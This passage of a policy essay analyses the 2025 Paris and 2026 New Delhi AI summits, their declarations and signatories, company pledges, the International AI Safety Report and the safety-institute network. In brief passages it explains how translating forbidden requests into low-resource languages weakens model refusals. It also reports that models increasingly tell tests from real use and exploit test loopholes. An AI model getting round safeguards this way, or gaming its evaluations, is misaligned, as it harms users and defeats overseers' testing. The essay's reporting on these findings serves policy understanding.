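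That suspicion is reasonable, since large companies can afford compliance departments that start-ups often can't. But it only discredits warnings from people who gain by them, and many of the warnings came from academics with nothing to sell. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI, made a similar reply in *Emergency blog post*, which he wrote at the airport on his way home. He agreed that officials should watch for industry capture, but pointed out that company staff had little to gain from raising the alarm under this administration and continued to do so anyway.

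Vance's speech left room for some forms of cooperation. He called for "international regulatory regimes" that would foster AI instead of strangling it, and promised to work with allies to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse. Near the end he said that concerns about safety did not all "go out the window, but focus matters". Brundage thought this was in some respects a stronger acknowledgement of the problem than the leaked draft of the Statement. He took the speech as a hint that Vance might accept light rules aimed only at the most extreme risks.

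That interpretation is generous, because Vance also said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" and described no safety measure he would support. He warned other countries that partnering with authoritarian regimes "never pays off in the long-term", which listeners widely took to mean China, which had sent Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing to the summit. Vance was describing the kind of contest in which Krasner and Jervis had expected little from international regimes.

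Press reports gave more specific reasons for the missing American signature. According to the RUSI commentary, the Times reported on the first day that Washington had stipulated that the text should not refer to existential risk, AI's effect on the environment or the United Nations. The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign ‘inclusive’ AI declaration at summit* reported American concern about the words "sustainable and inclusive". If the Times was right, the hosts met only one of the three conditions. The final text refers several times to the United Nations and has a passage on energy, but it never mentions existential risk. The draft of 7 February didn't mention it either, though American officials may have asked for the omission before then.

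### The British refusal

Britain briefly explained its refusal. A government spokesperson said that it agreed with much of the declaration but that the text "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" or sufficiently address "harder questions" about national security. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* also reported that Britain had signed the summit's other agreements, on sustainability and cybersecurity. Five months later, a member of the House of Lords asked about the refusal. Twycross (2025), the minister for gambling and heritage, replied by letter in almost the same words and added that the government was "clear in our ambition" to bring forward AI legislation.

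The US and UK appear to have had nearly opposite objections. Vance wanted less international regulation, while British officials said the text did too little on governance and security. The Law Gazette likewise concluded that the two governments had refused "apparently for contrary reasons".

Many people did not believe the British account. Reports had circulated before the signing that Britain would stay out after the Americans objected to the wording. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what in the text the government disagreed with. *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025), by the fact-checking charity Full Fact, criticised the government for staying out. A Downing Street spokesman said, "This isn't about the US," and described the decision as a matter of Britain's own national interest, according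 to The Independent's *AI communique did not reflect UK’s stance on ‘opportunity and security’* (2025).

Britain's stated reason is consistent with the text, which omits cyberattacks and biological weapons, the security questions raised at Bletchley. A footnote in the Élysée's copy limits the Statement to civil uses of AI, but governments could still have written about terrorists who misuse a commercial chatbot. However, governments often sign texts that disappoint them, and Britain had little to lose by signing this one, while refusing offended France. The stated reason is therefore probably not the whole reason. The likeliest additional one is that Britain did not want to stand apart from a new American administration, though no official has confirmed this.

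### What the refusals are evidence of

The Statement contained almost no safety cooperation, so the missing signatures are poor evidence that the US and UK, which had built the first safety institutes, gave up on such cooperation at that point.

The list of signatures does not reliably show which governments care most about safety. A government that wants compulsory testing of frontier models might refuse to sign because the text is too thin, while one that wants no international rules on AI might refuse because it dislikes the clauses on inclusion and the United Nations. A third, with no particular view on frontier risk, might sign because it would like help with data centres.

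The same reasoning applies to China, because signing the Paris text committed it to no more on frontier risk than the US ruled out by refusing. A text that repeated the Bletchley language on catastrophic harm, or gave the safety institutes a task and a deadline, would have been a real test of all three governments, but nobody presented one.

Other evidence from the same week is better, but mixed. The American and British institutes were still testing frontier models together, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh, and the United States still chaired the international network of institutes. Britain renamed its own institute that week, replacing "Safety" with "Security", but the institute kept testing models. Vance, however, told world leaders that safety was the wrong subject. This deliberate statement of priorities by the American vice president is stronger evidence of where cooperation was heading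 than the unsigned declaration.

### Money, energy and a foundation

At the summit, Macron said that private investors would put €109 billion into AI in France. This included €30 billion to €50 billion from the United Arab Emirates for a very large data centre campus and €20 billion from the Canadian investment firm Brookfield. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, launched InvestAI, a €200 billion programme for European AI that included €20 billion for four "gigafactories", computing centres big enough to train very large models. More than 60 European companies formed a group that planned to invest €150 billion over five years. These figures are for announced plans, not actual spending, and some of the investment may already have been planned before the summit.

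The largest new organisation was Current AI, a foundation to pay for public goods such as open datasets and software tools. France announced a $400 million endowment for it. The Élysée's copy of the Statement lists nine founding members of the wider public interest effort: Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia.

France, the UN Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union also launched a coalition on AI's environmental effects. The coalition started with 91 partners, including 37 technology companies, according to the French Ministry for Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025). The head of the International Energy Agency announced an observatory on energy, AI and data centres, to open on 10 April, as Climate Action reported. Another group, backed by OpenAI, Discord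 and Roblox, set out to build free tools for detecting images of child sexual abuse.

Paris did quite well at creating institutions that could last, but not at addressing frontier risk. A foundation with hundreds of millions of dollars can outlast the team that hosted the summit, which was less certain for most of the arrangements made at Bletchley and Seoul.

Paris is harder to rate well on GovAI's criteria. The French presidency announced that India would host next, so the series would continue, but the Statement has no timetable, scope or method for choosing later hosts. The United States and China both sent senior officials. Vance was the vice president, and Zhang outranked the vice minister China had sent to Bletchley. But only China signed, and Vance left before Macron's closing speech. Because Paris was the deadline for earlier promises, several companies had published frameworks,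 but governments did not use the main programme to examine them.

### Reactions

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute campaigns on extreme risks from AI, and David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute also complained that it had done too little about risk. Kevin Roose of the New York Times wrote that he was most surprised that policymakers couldn't seem to grasp how soon powerful systems might arrive. Jeremy Kahn of Fortune described an "AI festival" with a late-night dance party, in contrast to the sober mood at Bletchley.

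Other critics were more worried about American interests. Gregory Allen, who runs AI work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told NPR (Shivaram, 2025) that there was some reason to fear overregulation. But he thought that "completely throwing out the baby with the bathwater" on safety would give China a chance to lead on it. If he was right, even a government that cared only about competing with China would have a reason to keep working on safety.

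Some people were pleased. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, praised Vance for rejecting European precaution in favour of letting people innovate without asking permission. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, told the summit that the biggest risk was "missing out". *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, by the Oxford ethicists and lawyers Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, also approved of the shift away from the earlier focus on AI safety. They wanted international governance of AI to cover more than extreme risks but, as their title suggests, did not think Paris had delivered it.

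Ó hÉigeartaigh admitted that he and many others had underestimated how fast political priorities were changing, and he advised against trying to steer the Indian summit back to Bletchley's goals. He thought that covering extreme risk, growth, inclusion and present harms in one meeting would produce watered-down results on all of them. He wanted a separate process on security, run by technical experts and starting with the American and British institutes. Washington might accept this more easily because it would cover only the most advanced models and involve no broad regulation. China, the United States and Britain also had a common enemy in criminal gangs, since each country has far more computer systems to protect than any gang does.

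She and Velasco both worried about the breadth of the series but disagreed about what to do. She wanted to narrow it, while he wanted to leave it broad and do the serious work elsewhere. Her plan would include China from the start, whereas his would begin with two allies and bring China in later, perhaps through a country such as Singapore, which he conceded would be tricky. He also thought that a major security incident could raise concern quickly, much as Guest had expected of a risk awareness moment.

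### Why the summit changed course

People at the time offered four explanations, and the dates help to separate them.

The French chose a broad programme well before Donald Trump won the US election in November 2024. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by Singh and Verdier, the co-chairs of a working group on governance, reports that the group had been meeting for seven months by the time of the summit. It must therefore have started by about July 2024, when Joe Biden was still president. Its members included 29 states, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations, and it took "a broad lens", with safety frameworks as one subject among several. Two months before the group started, the Seoul summit had already added innovation and inclusivity to safety, and Biden's government had signed its declaration.

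Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and revoked Biden's order on AI the same day. Had he lost the election, Vance would not have given his speech, and the United States would probably have signed a similar text, since it had already accepted an agenda that went beyond safety in Seoul. Britain would then have had much less reason to refuse. The election may also have changed how the French handled the safety part of their own programme. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attended, saw the whole event as an adjustment to "post-election political realities", but he cites no document or official to show that the organisers moved the risk sessions for that reason.

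The organisers documented their worry about European competitiveness in an Élysée note on attractiveness and champions, published before the summit, and the investment announcements followed the same plan. Macron told delegates that Europe had been "too slow" for investors and called on the EU to simplify its regulation. According to the German broadcaster DW, he also defended some rules as necessary for trust in his closing speech, so he was not simply repeating Vance. But he was trying to attract €109 billion in investment, which gave him an obvious reason not to open the meeting with a discussion of catastrophe.

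DeepSeek is the weakest of the four explanations for the agenda. The Chinese company released R1, a model that rivalled OpenAI's o1, on 20 January, three weeks before the summit. The release frightened investors and encouraged governments to talk about national champions, and Shivaram cited it on NPR as a sign that American leadership was not guaranteed. But the five themes were already many months old, and the investment package was too large to assemble in three weeks. DeepSeek probably made the race more prominent in the speeches.

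The hosts therefore did most to move frontier risk out of the centre, in large part because of their interest in investment. The new American administration turned this change of focus into an open disagreement. Each host sets its own programme, so France could rewrite it without anyone's permission, and India would have the same freedom a year later.

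## New Delhi, February 2026

Like France, India used its freedom as host to change the summit's subject. Its AI Impact Summit, which opened in New Delhi on 16 February 2026, was about getting AI to people who did not yet have it. India was the first developing country to host a summit in the series. The organisers planned five days but kept the public exhibition open for a sixth, until 21 February, because of the crowds.

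The programme's three themes, which the organisers called sutras, were people, planet and progress. Seven working groups, or chakras, prepared the results. One dealt with safe and trusted AI, and none was devoted to frontier risk. The others dealt with science, skills and training, the use of AI for growth and public benefit, social inclusion, resilient and energy-efficient systems, and affordable access for more countries to computing power, data and models.

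About 118 countries took part in the New Delhi summit, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026). *India's AI Trajectory* (2026), a review by the consultancy The Asia Group, counted more than 20 heads of state, 60 ministers and over 500,000 attendees. The Bletchley Park summit had about 150 guests. The New Delhi exhibition had more than 300 exhibitors from 30 countries. India also set a Guinness World Record when 250,946 people pledged to use AI responsibly within 24 hours, according to the government magazine New India Samachar (2026).

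### The case for putting access first

Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, told the opening session that the prime minister, Narendra Modi, wanted to "democratise" AI, deploy it at scale and make it accessible to all. He said that once countries had harnessed the benefits, they would also have to find "collective solutions for mitigating risks", according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026).

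The argument for this order of business is stronger than its slogans suggest. Suppose a chatbot can diagnose crop diseases from a photograph. A farmer gets nothing from it if her village has no connection, if it handles her language badly, or if the local agricultural office has nobody who can set it up. Even good limits on dangerous models would solve none of these problems. Most countries also have no frontier developer to regulate. Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, said during the summit week that smaller states cannot dictate the rules for systems that come from elsewhere, but can turn scientific knowledge into policy. If she is right, about 95 of the 100 governments at a summit on frontier thresholds would have little say in setting them.

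India's argument is a strong reason to fund access to AI but a much weaker reason to devote this summit to it, because frontier risk crosses borders. If a model helped somebody start a pandemic, a country with few hospitals would suffer more than a country with many, so poorer governments have at least as much reason as rich ones to care about the danger. Velasco's earlier objection also applies, since development banks and UN agencies already work on connectivity and skills, whereas the summits were the only regular meeting of leaders on frontier risk.

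### The Declaration

Governments endorsed one main text, the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact, which India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published with the list of endorsers. It has a preamble, a short section on each of the seven subjects, and a conclusion.

The section closest to frontier risk is three sentences long and headed "Secure and Trusted AI", although the working group's subject had been "safe and trusted AI". The governments called secure, trustworthy and robust AI "foundational to building trust" and noted that a deeper understanding of "the potential security aspects" remained important. They recognised the importance of industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation". They also recognised the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices that anyone can adapt.

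The Declaration does not contain the words "safety", "risk", "harm", "frontier" or "governance". It also does not mention Bletchley, Seoul or Paris, the International AI Safety Report or a next summit. In Paris, the governments had praised the earlier meetings and noted the companies' promises. The New Delhi text mentions "security aspects" but does not make clear what they are. IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes* lists twelve documents among the official results, and the only one with "safety" in its title is about children.

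The Declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times in fewer than a thousand words. In it, the governments "take note of" a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a Global AI Impact Commons for sharing successful uses, a network of scientific institutions and several sets of principles. In diplomatic language, this means acknowledging that they exist without approving them. The governments came closest to a promise when they said they would "work to foster shared understanding", while respecting national sovereignty. The Declaration scores about as low as a text can on obligation, precision and delegation. The Bletchley Declaration was not binding either, but it came with a scientific report that had a chair and a deadline.

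EU governments received a revised draft of the summit declaration on 10 February, nine days before the leaders met. That draft, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), differs from the final version only in small corrections and in the blanks left for the number and names of countries, so the text was not weakened at the last minute.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, described the summit series as moving from the existential risks of frontier AI to its real-world impact. New Delhi failed the agenda test more clearly than Paris, where the paragraph on safety still included one specific danger, false information.

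### Who endorsed it

Reported numbers of endorsers differ mostly because governments kept joining. On 21 February Vaishnaw announced 88 endorsers, 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The foreign ministry's later list has 92 entries: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that lends to poor rural areas.

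That list includes the United States, the United Kingdom and the rest of the G7, as well as China and Russia. Of the 28 countries that supported the Bletchley Declaration, only Nigeria and Turkey are missing.

| Text | Countries | US | UK | China | Most specific passage on severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
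| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 27 | Yes | Yes | No | Help with chemical or biological weapons, and evasion of human oversight |
| Paris Statement, 2025 | 58 | No | No | Yes | None |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 90 | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |

The New Delhi Declaration has the most signatories of any of the summit texts and requires the least of them. This fits the argument by Downs and colleagues that states sign agreements they can keep without changing anything. Iran and Israel endorsed the Declaration, as did Russia and Ukraine, and Cuba and the United States. Governments this hostile to one another seldom agree on a text that requires them to do anything.

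The New Delhi list therefore narrowly passes the participation test. China signed, but one participant found hardly any Chinese people at the event, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026). The dates overlapped with the Chinese New Year holiday, which may explain most of the absence.

Britain's signature also casts some doubt on its stated reason for refusing to sign in Paris, which was that the text had too little on global governance and national security. The New Delhi text was worse by those standards, with nothing on global governance and three vague sentences on security, but Britain signed it, as did the United States. This fits the suspicion that Britain had not wanted to stand apart from Washington in Paris. British officials may instead have stopped expecting much from these texts, or not wanted to offend India.

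### "We totally reject global governance of AI"

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the American delegation, which was less senior than the one Vice President Vance had led in Paris. Two under secretaries and the ambassador to India came with Kratsios, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

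Kratsios (2026) stated the American position in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*: "We totally reject global governance of AI." He said that the Trump administration had taken this view many times. He argued that governance had to be local because it concerns "the particular needs and interests of particular people", and he told other governments not to join international efforts that were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination".

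He welcomed the summits' names moving from safety to action to impact, but suspected the change was little more than "cosmetic". He said too many forums kept up "a general atmosphere of fear", and named the Global Dialogue on AI Governance at the United Nations as one of them. He argued that a focus on "safety and speculative risks" would hold back competition, protect established companies and leave developing countries outside the AI economy.

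Kratsios went further than Vance, who in Paris had still called for international regulatory regimes that would help AI grow. He also used India's own concern, access for poorer countries, to argue against rules on frontier risk. That argument works only if the rules would apply to people who use AI in those countries. Requiring a handful of developers to test their largest models might delay a release or raise its price a little, but it would not stop a Kenyan hospital from buying the service.

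Kratsios also compared AI with nuclear power, which he said the world had abandoned for decades and left unrealised. The comparison is awkward for him because more than 400 reactors operate around the world, even though nuclear energy has the best-known international inspection body of any technology.

He offered governments American technology. "Real AI sovereignty", he said, meant "owning and using best-in-class technology" rather than trying to build everything at home. The United States would help fit foreign companies' products into American systems, direct development finance towards AI, and send volunteers with technical skills through a new branch of the Peace Corps. The closest the speech came to a shared international rule was its support for industry-led standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

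Kratsios spoke on Friday 20 February, before the expected leaders' statement, according to an agency report in the Daily Tribune, *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026). Within the week, the United States had endorsed the Declaration. The endorsement was consistent with rejecting global AI governance, because the Declaration sets up no authority or rules, repeats that everything in it is voluntary, and names national sovereignty in its preamble.

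The Declaration also avoids nearly everything in the Paris text that Washington had reportedly objected to. It drops the words "sustainable" and "inclusive", mentions neither existential risk nor the United Nations, and discusses energy and natural resources in terms of efficiency. Kratsios did not mention the Declaration in his speech, so the link between these changes and Washington's objections is inferred from the wording. But endorsing the text required no concession from governments that reject global governance and gave nothing to those that want it.

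India and the United States reached a more substantive agreement that Friday, the most consequential side deal of the summit. India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on supply chains for semiconductors and other parts of the AI industry. Fortune (2026) described the alliance's purpose as countering the AI efforts of China, which was also a signatory of the summit's common text.

### What the companies promised

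On 19 February Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Asia Group lists eleven signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI from abroad, and BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket from India. Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* leaves Amazon and Cohere off its list. All seven foreign companies had also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. No Chinese company signed the New Delhi commitments, and neither did xAI or Mistral.

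The pledge contains two promises, and Millennium Post's *Leading AI firms, innovators make ‘New Delhi AI Impact Pledge’* follows their text closely. In one, each company promises that by the next summit it will publish anonymized statistics on how people use AI, grouped into categories, or contribute such statistics to an international effort. This is meant to help governments plan for changes in jobs, skills and education.

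The other promise is that the companies will evaluate how well their systems work in "a subset of languages and cultural contexts" and build tests with local partners for languages underrepresented in existing tests. They keep "flexibility" over which tools, benchmarks and systems they use. A company that tested one model in Hindi and Swahili would have kept the evaluation part of this promise.

The New Delhi commitments are promises to measure and publish information about the spread of AI and the quality of the service. They do not require signatories to refrain from anything or to change a product, however bad the results. The Seoul commitments, by contrast, required a company in extreme cases not to develop or deploy a model. Five days after the New Delhi announcement, Anthropic replaced its own pledge to pause with one that depended on its competitors. This did not come close to breaching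 the commitments it had just signed.

Unlike most summit promises, the usage promise has a date and a visible product, so in June 2027 anyone can check who published. The Asia Group expects companies to report progress through the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 scheme in which developers answer a common set of questions about their practices. But the promise adds little for some companies. Anthropic had been publishing an index of how people use Claude at work since February 2025, and OpenAI released a large study of ChatGPT use that September. Officials will learn most from companies that had published little about usage before.

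Fortune called the pair "safety commitments", but the one on usage statistics is not about safety and the one on languages is only partly about it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the industry's own safety body, explains how language affects safety. Most safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, and tests for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons abilities are mostly in English. Safety training works less well in other languages, so a model may answer a forbidden request that it would refuse in English if somebody translates it into a language with little training data.

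The brief cites a joint exercise, led by Singapore's safety institute, in which testers translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages. Defences against users trying to persuade a model to break its rules were consistently the weakest tested, especially outside English. The Forum described the New Delhi commitments as recognition of the gap.

A development agenda and a frontier-risk agenda can overlap. Tests in Telugu could help both an Indian patient who wants sound advice and an official who worries about biological weapons. But the companies did not promise tests for biological weapons risks. Their text is about performance and "high-quality experiences for users".

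### What safety advocates asked for

In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute published recommendations for the New Delhi programme and its participants, and an overview of what current systems could do. Its page about the series is still titled *AI Safety Summits*, a name that no host since Britain has adopted. The institute says there that it takes part because companies are racing to build systems that malicious groups could use for cyberattacks or biochemical weapons, power may gather in a few private hands, and governments need to act together. Before the Paris summit it had asked for shared science on the risks, international cooperation and clear safety standards. The New Delhi Declaration calls for international cooperation in general terms but does not mention shared science on the risks or safety standards.

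Its co-founder Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic, made the case in person on 20 February, at a session run by AI Safety Connect, a group that convenes officials and researchers at each summit. Digital Watch Observatory's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) summarises the discussion. Tallinn said the most pressing danger was the "cut-throat race" inside leading laboratories towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He wanted the laboratories to slow down and be more open. He thought even a ban on superintelligence was feasible with broad scientific agreement and public support, and pointed to a petition with 130,000 signatures. He no longer expected investors to restrain the companies, because a company can easily replace the money if one investor withholds it.

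Mathias Cormann, the head of the OECD, asked for something more modest. He gave priority to coordinated transparency and the reporting of AI incidents, and thought a common reporting system might grow into an international centre for responding to them. Gobind Singh Deo, Malaysia's digital minister, warned that standards have no effect without an agency to enforce them. Governments could have met these requests in a single paragraph of the Declaration, for instance by asking the OECD to run the reporting system, but they did not. The companies' commitments do not cover incidents either.

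AI Safety Connect held a full day of panels earlier in the week, and Dick Schoof, the Dutch prime minister, spoke about leadership in AI safety. Fifteen research institutions from India, Africa, Latin America and elsewhere started a Global South Network for Trustworthy AI to do safety research suited to developing countries. After Paris, Ó hÉigeartaigh had advised moving the serious work on extreme risks out of the main summit, and to some extent this happened. AI Safety Connect now meets every six months, at the summits and at the UN General Assembly. Its meetings can build trust and spread ideas, but they don't bind governments.

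### A trade fair, or a wider table

The harshest criticism came from TechPolicy.Press, an online publication on technology and democracy. One article argued that India, like France, had treated the summit mainly as a trade event, and that a declaration from Delhi was unlikely to lead to real commitments on governance. Another objected to the status given to business. Chief executives had a roundtable with Modi and a place beside governments at the leaders' events, which gave multinational companies "parity with sovereign governments", while trade unions, civil society and human rights defenders had no equivalent platform.

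Much evidence supports the first charge. According to the Asia Group's review of the week, investment commitments exceeded $250 billion, including $110 billion from Reliance Industries and $100 billion from the Adani Group. Some of the money was already planned, such as Microsoft's $50 billion for poorer countries and Google's $15 billion data hub in Visakhapatnam. At the exhibition, one university had to leave its stall after a representative presented a Chinese-made robot dog as the university's own work.

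The defence of the summit is that it included people whom earlier hosts had left out. Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, said it was good for the world that AI was "not just viewed as a race between the U.S. and China", according to NBC News' *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*. He thought India rejected that view most confidently. The published lists of supporting countries show that participation did broaden. Three African countries and two from Latin America supported the Bletchley Declaration. Twelve African countries, including Ethiopia, Mozambique and Senegal, and thirteen from Latin America and the Caribbean endorsed the New Delhi text.

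Although participation was wider, Nigeria, which had been at Bletchley and Seoul, is not on the New Delhi list, and neither is South Africa. High attendance also does not answer the criticism about governance, since the newcomers arrived to a finished text that contained nothing to bargain over. The turnout does show that governments will come in large numbers when the subject is their own access to AI. Bletchley did not test whether they would come in such numbers to discuss frontier risk, because Sunak's officials had kept the guest list short.

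## The scientific report, the network of institutes and the question of a secretariat

The International AI Safety Report, which governments asked for at Bletchley Park, and the network of national safety institutes that leaders planned in Seoul have both continued regardless of the theme each host chose. They are the most durable products of the early summits. Neither depends on further summits, but both need staff, much of which the British government supplies.

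### The International AI Safety Report

The UK government's published rules for the first edition made Yoshua Bengio, as chair, responsible for the whole document and gave him the final decision on its content. They also repeated the Bletchley condition that the writers make no policy recommendations. They provided for only two versions, both in 2024, and required the secretariat to explore ways to continue afterwards. The second version came out about a month late, and three more documents have followed.

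| Date | Edition | Next summit at the time |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Interim report | Seoul |
| January 2025 | First full report | Paris |
| October 2025 | First key update, on new capabilities and their risks | New Delhi |
| November 2025 | Second key update, on managing the risks | New Delhi |
| February 2026 | Second full report | New Delhi |

The key updates are short papers published between full editions. The team said it began writing them because the field was "advancing far too fast for a single annual report" (quoted in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). Meltzer and Triolo had recommended such quicker, lighter assessments in 2024.

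More than 30 people write the full report. Outside specialists read the early drafts, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The writers then send a consolidated draft to an advisory panel nominated by governments and international organisations, to senior academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, and to companies and civil society groups. The 18 companies that reviewed the 2026 edition included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not xAI, Mistral or any Chinese developer. The writers adopt comments "where appropriate", so reviewers have no veto.

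The UK government said the guiding principles drew on bodies such as the IPCC, the climate panel that Suleyman and Schmidt had also taken as their model. But governments have much more control over the IPCC's conclusions than over Bengio's report, because their delegates approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line. This is slow and can weaken the wording, but a government finds it hard to disown a sentence its delegates accepted. Bengio's panel gives only technical feedback, and the report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. His team can therefore publish quickly and bluntly, but any government can ignore the result.

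The writers may not give policy advice, but they can still describe the evidence and current practice in detail. They report that testing before release has become less reliable because models more often tell a test from real use and exploit loopholes in it. They also report that most risk management is voluntary and that a few jurisdictions have started to turn some practices into law, but they may not recommend that others do the same. They describe policymakers as facing an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench measures that don't work and waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. They do not say which is better, and governments as different as those of China, France and Saudi Arabia could hardly have put their names to the report if they had.

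The 2026 edition also drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, which the 2025 edition had included. While the summits were moving away from frontier risk, Bengio's team limited the report to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They wanted it to complement a new UN scientific panel instead of duplicating it.

### Who backs the report

Governments back the report mainly by nominating someone to the advisory panel. The 2026 edition lists nominees from 29 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations. The countries include China, India, Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Britain, France, Germany and Japan, but not the United States. In July 2025, the panel list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* still described the members as nominees of the 30 nations invited to Bletchley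 Park and of the three international bodies.

When the report came out on 3 February 2026, Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to sign it, though it had commented on earlier versions. The US Department of Commerce, which the 2025 edition had named, did not answer a request for comment. American officials may have disliked something in the text, or they may equally have been avoiding international commitments in general, since the United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January.

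The loss of the United States government's endorsement has had little practical effect so far. Researchers at Harvard, Stanford, Princeton and MIT still helped write or advise on the report, and the big American companies still reviewed it. But the report was meant to let governments start from the same facts, and the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, no longer endorses its account of them. China, which joined neither of the Seoul texts, remains on the panel. A forecast in 2023 that China would be the reluctant party would have been wrong in this case.

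Evidence from the summits is discouraging for the 2023 proposals for a climate-style panel, which assumed that shared facts would lead to shared rules. A full edition of the scientific report was ready before both the Paris and New Delhi summits, but neither declaration refers to it. The omission is odder in India's case, because Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister whose department organised the summit, wrote a foreword to the 2026 edition. He drew attention to thresholds for dangerous capabilities and to "if-then" commitments, in which a company promises safeguards if its model reaches a certain level, and he called the world's risk management frameworks immature. The declaration his government negotiated includes none of this.

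Researchers have used the report more than diplomats have. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a list of research problems that scientists from several countries consider important, bases its proposals partly on the report. The paper's steering committee included Bengio, Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell, as well as Andrew Yao and Lan Xue from China. The paper is a modest version of the consensus among American and Chinese experts that Oliver Guest had favoured.

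### The network of safety institutes

The leaders' statement of intent in Seoul led to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. By January 2025 the members were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU's AI Office. Kenya had joined although it had not signed the Seoul statement. Germany and Italy, which had signed it, were not members, and neither was China.

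The network met for the first time in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, two weeks after Donald Trump won the US election. The United States hosted and chaired the meeting. Members agreed a joint statement on how to assess the risks of advanced systems, and governments and foundations promised more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content. The most useful part of the meeting was a trial in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on academic knowledge, several languages, and whether it invented facts when answering from a given text.

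The trial showed how much small differences in method can change a result. Suppose a model completes a hacking task 30 per cent of the time. One institute gives it a single attempt per task and reports a success rate of 30 per cent. Another allows five independent attempts and counts a success if any of them works. The chance that all five fail is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent, so this institute reports 83 per cent. If their governments had agreed to require extra safeguards for rates above 50 per cent, the same model would need them in only one of the two countries.

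Members ran two more exercises in 2025. One, which the Frontier Model Forum later cited, tested two publicly downloadable models in ten languages. The testers found weaker safeguards outside English. They also found that automated graders were more reliable in some languages than in others, so people had to check the grades. The other exercise, in July, tested AI agents, with Singapore leading the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and Britain the work on cyberattacks. Because testing agents was so new, participants concentrated on how to run the tests and paid much less attention to the models' scores. The published list of participants included eight countries and the European Commission, but not the United States.

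The exercises did not examine any company's unreleased model, and no release depended on the outcome. Members took part by choice and set no common pass mark. This will disappoint anyone who hoped that the network would police frontier developers. The exercises are easier to defend as a first step towards the shared thresholds for severe risk that ministers had wanted in Seoul. Such thresholds are meaningless while two competent institutes can measure the same model and get different answers. The network has been doing this groundwork since 2024, but governments have not returned to the thresholds.

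### New names

Britain renamed its institute in the week of the Paris summit. In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December the network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the British institute became its coordinator. Members also met in San Diego that month, around the time of the research conference NeurIPS.

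The American change went furthest. In March 2025 the federal agency that houses the institute told partner scientists to remove "AI safety" and "responsible AI" from the skills expected of members, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that officials had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations". His department also told the renamed centre to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology, which makes it an awkward partner for institutes that want common methods to lead to common rules. In October 2026 the centre changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

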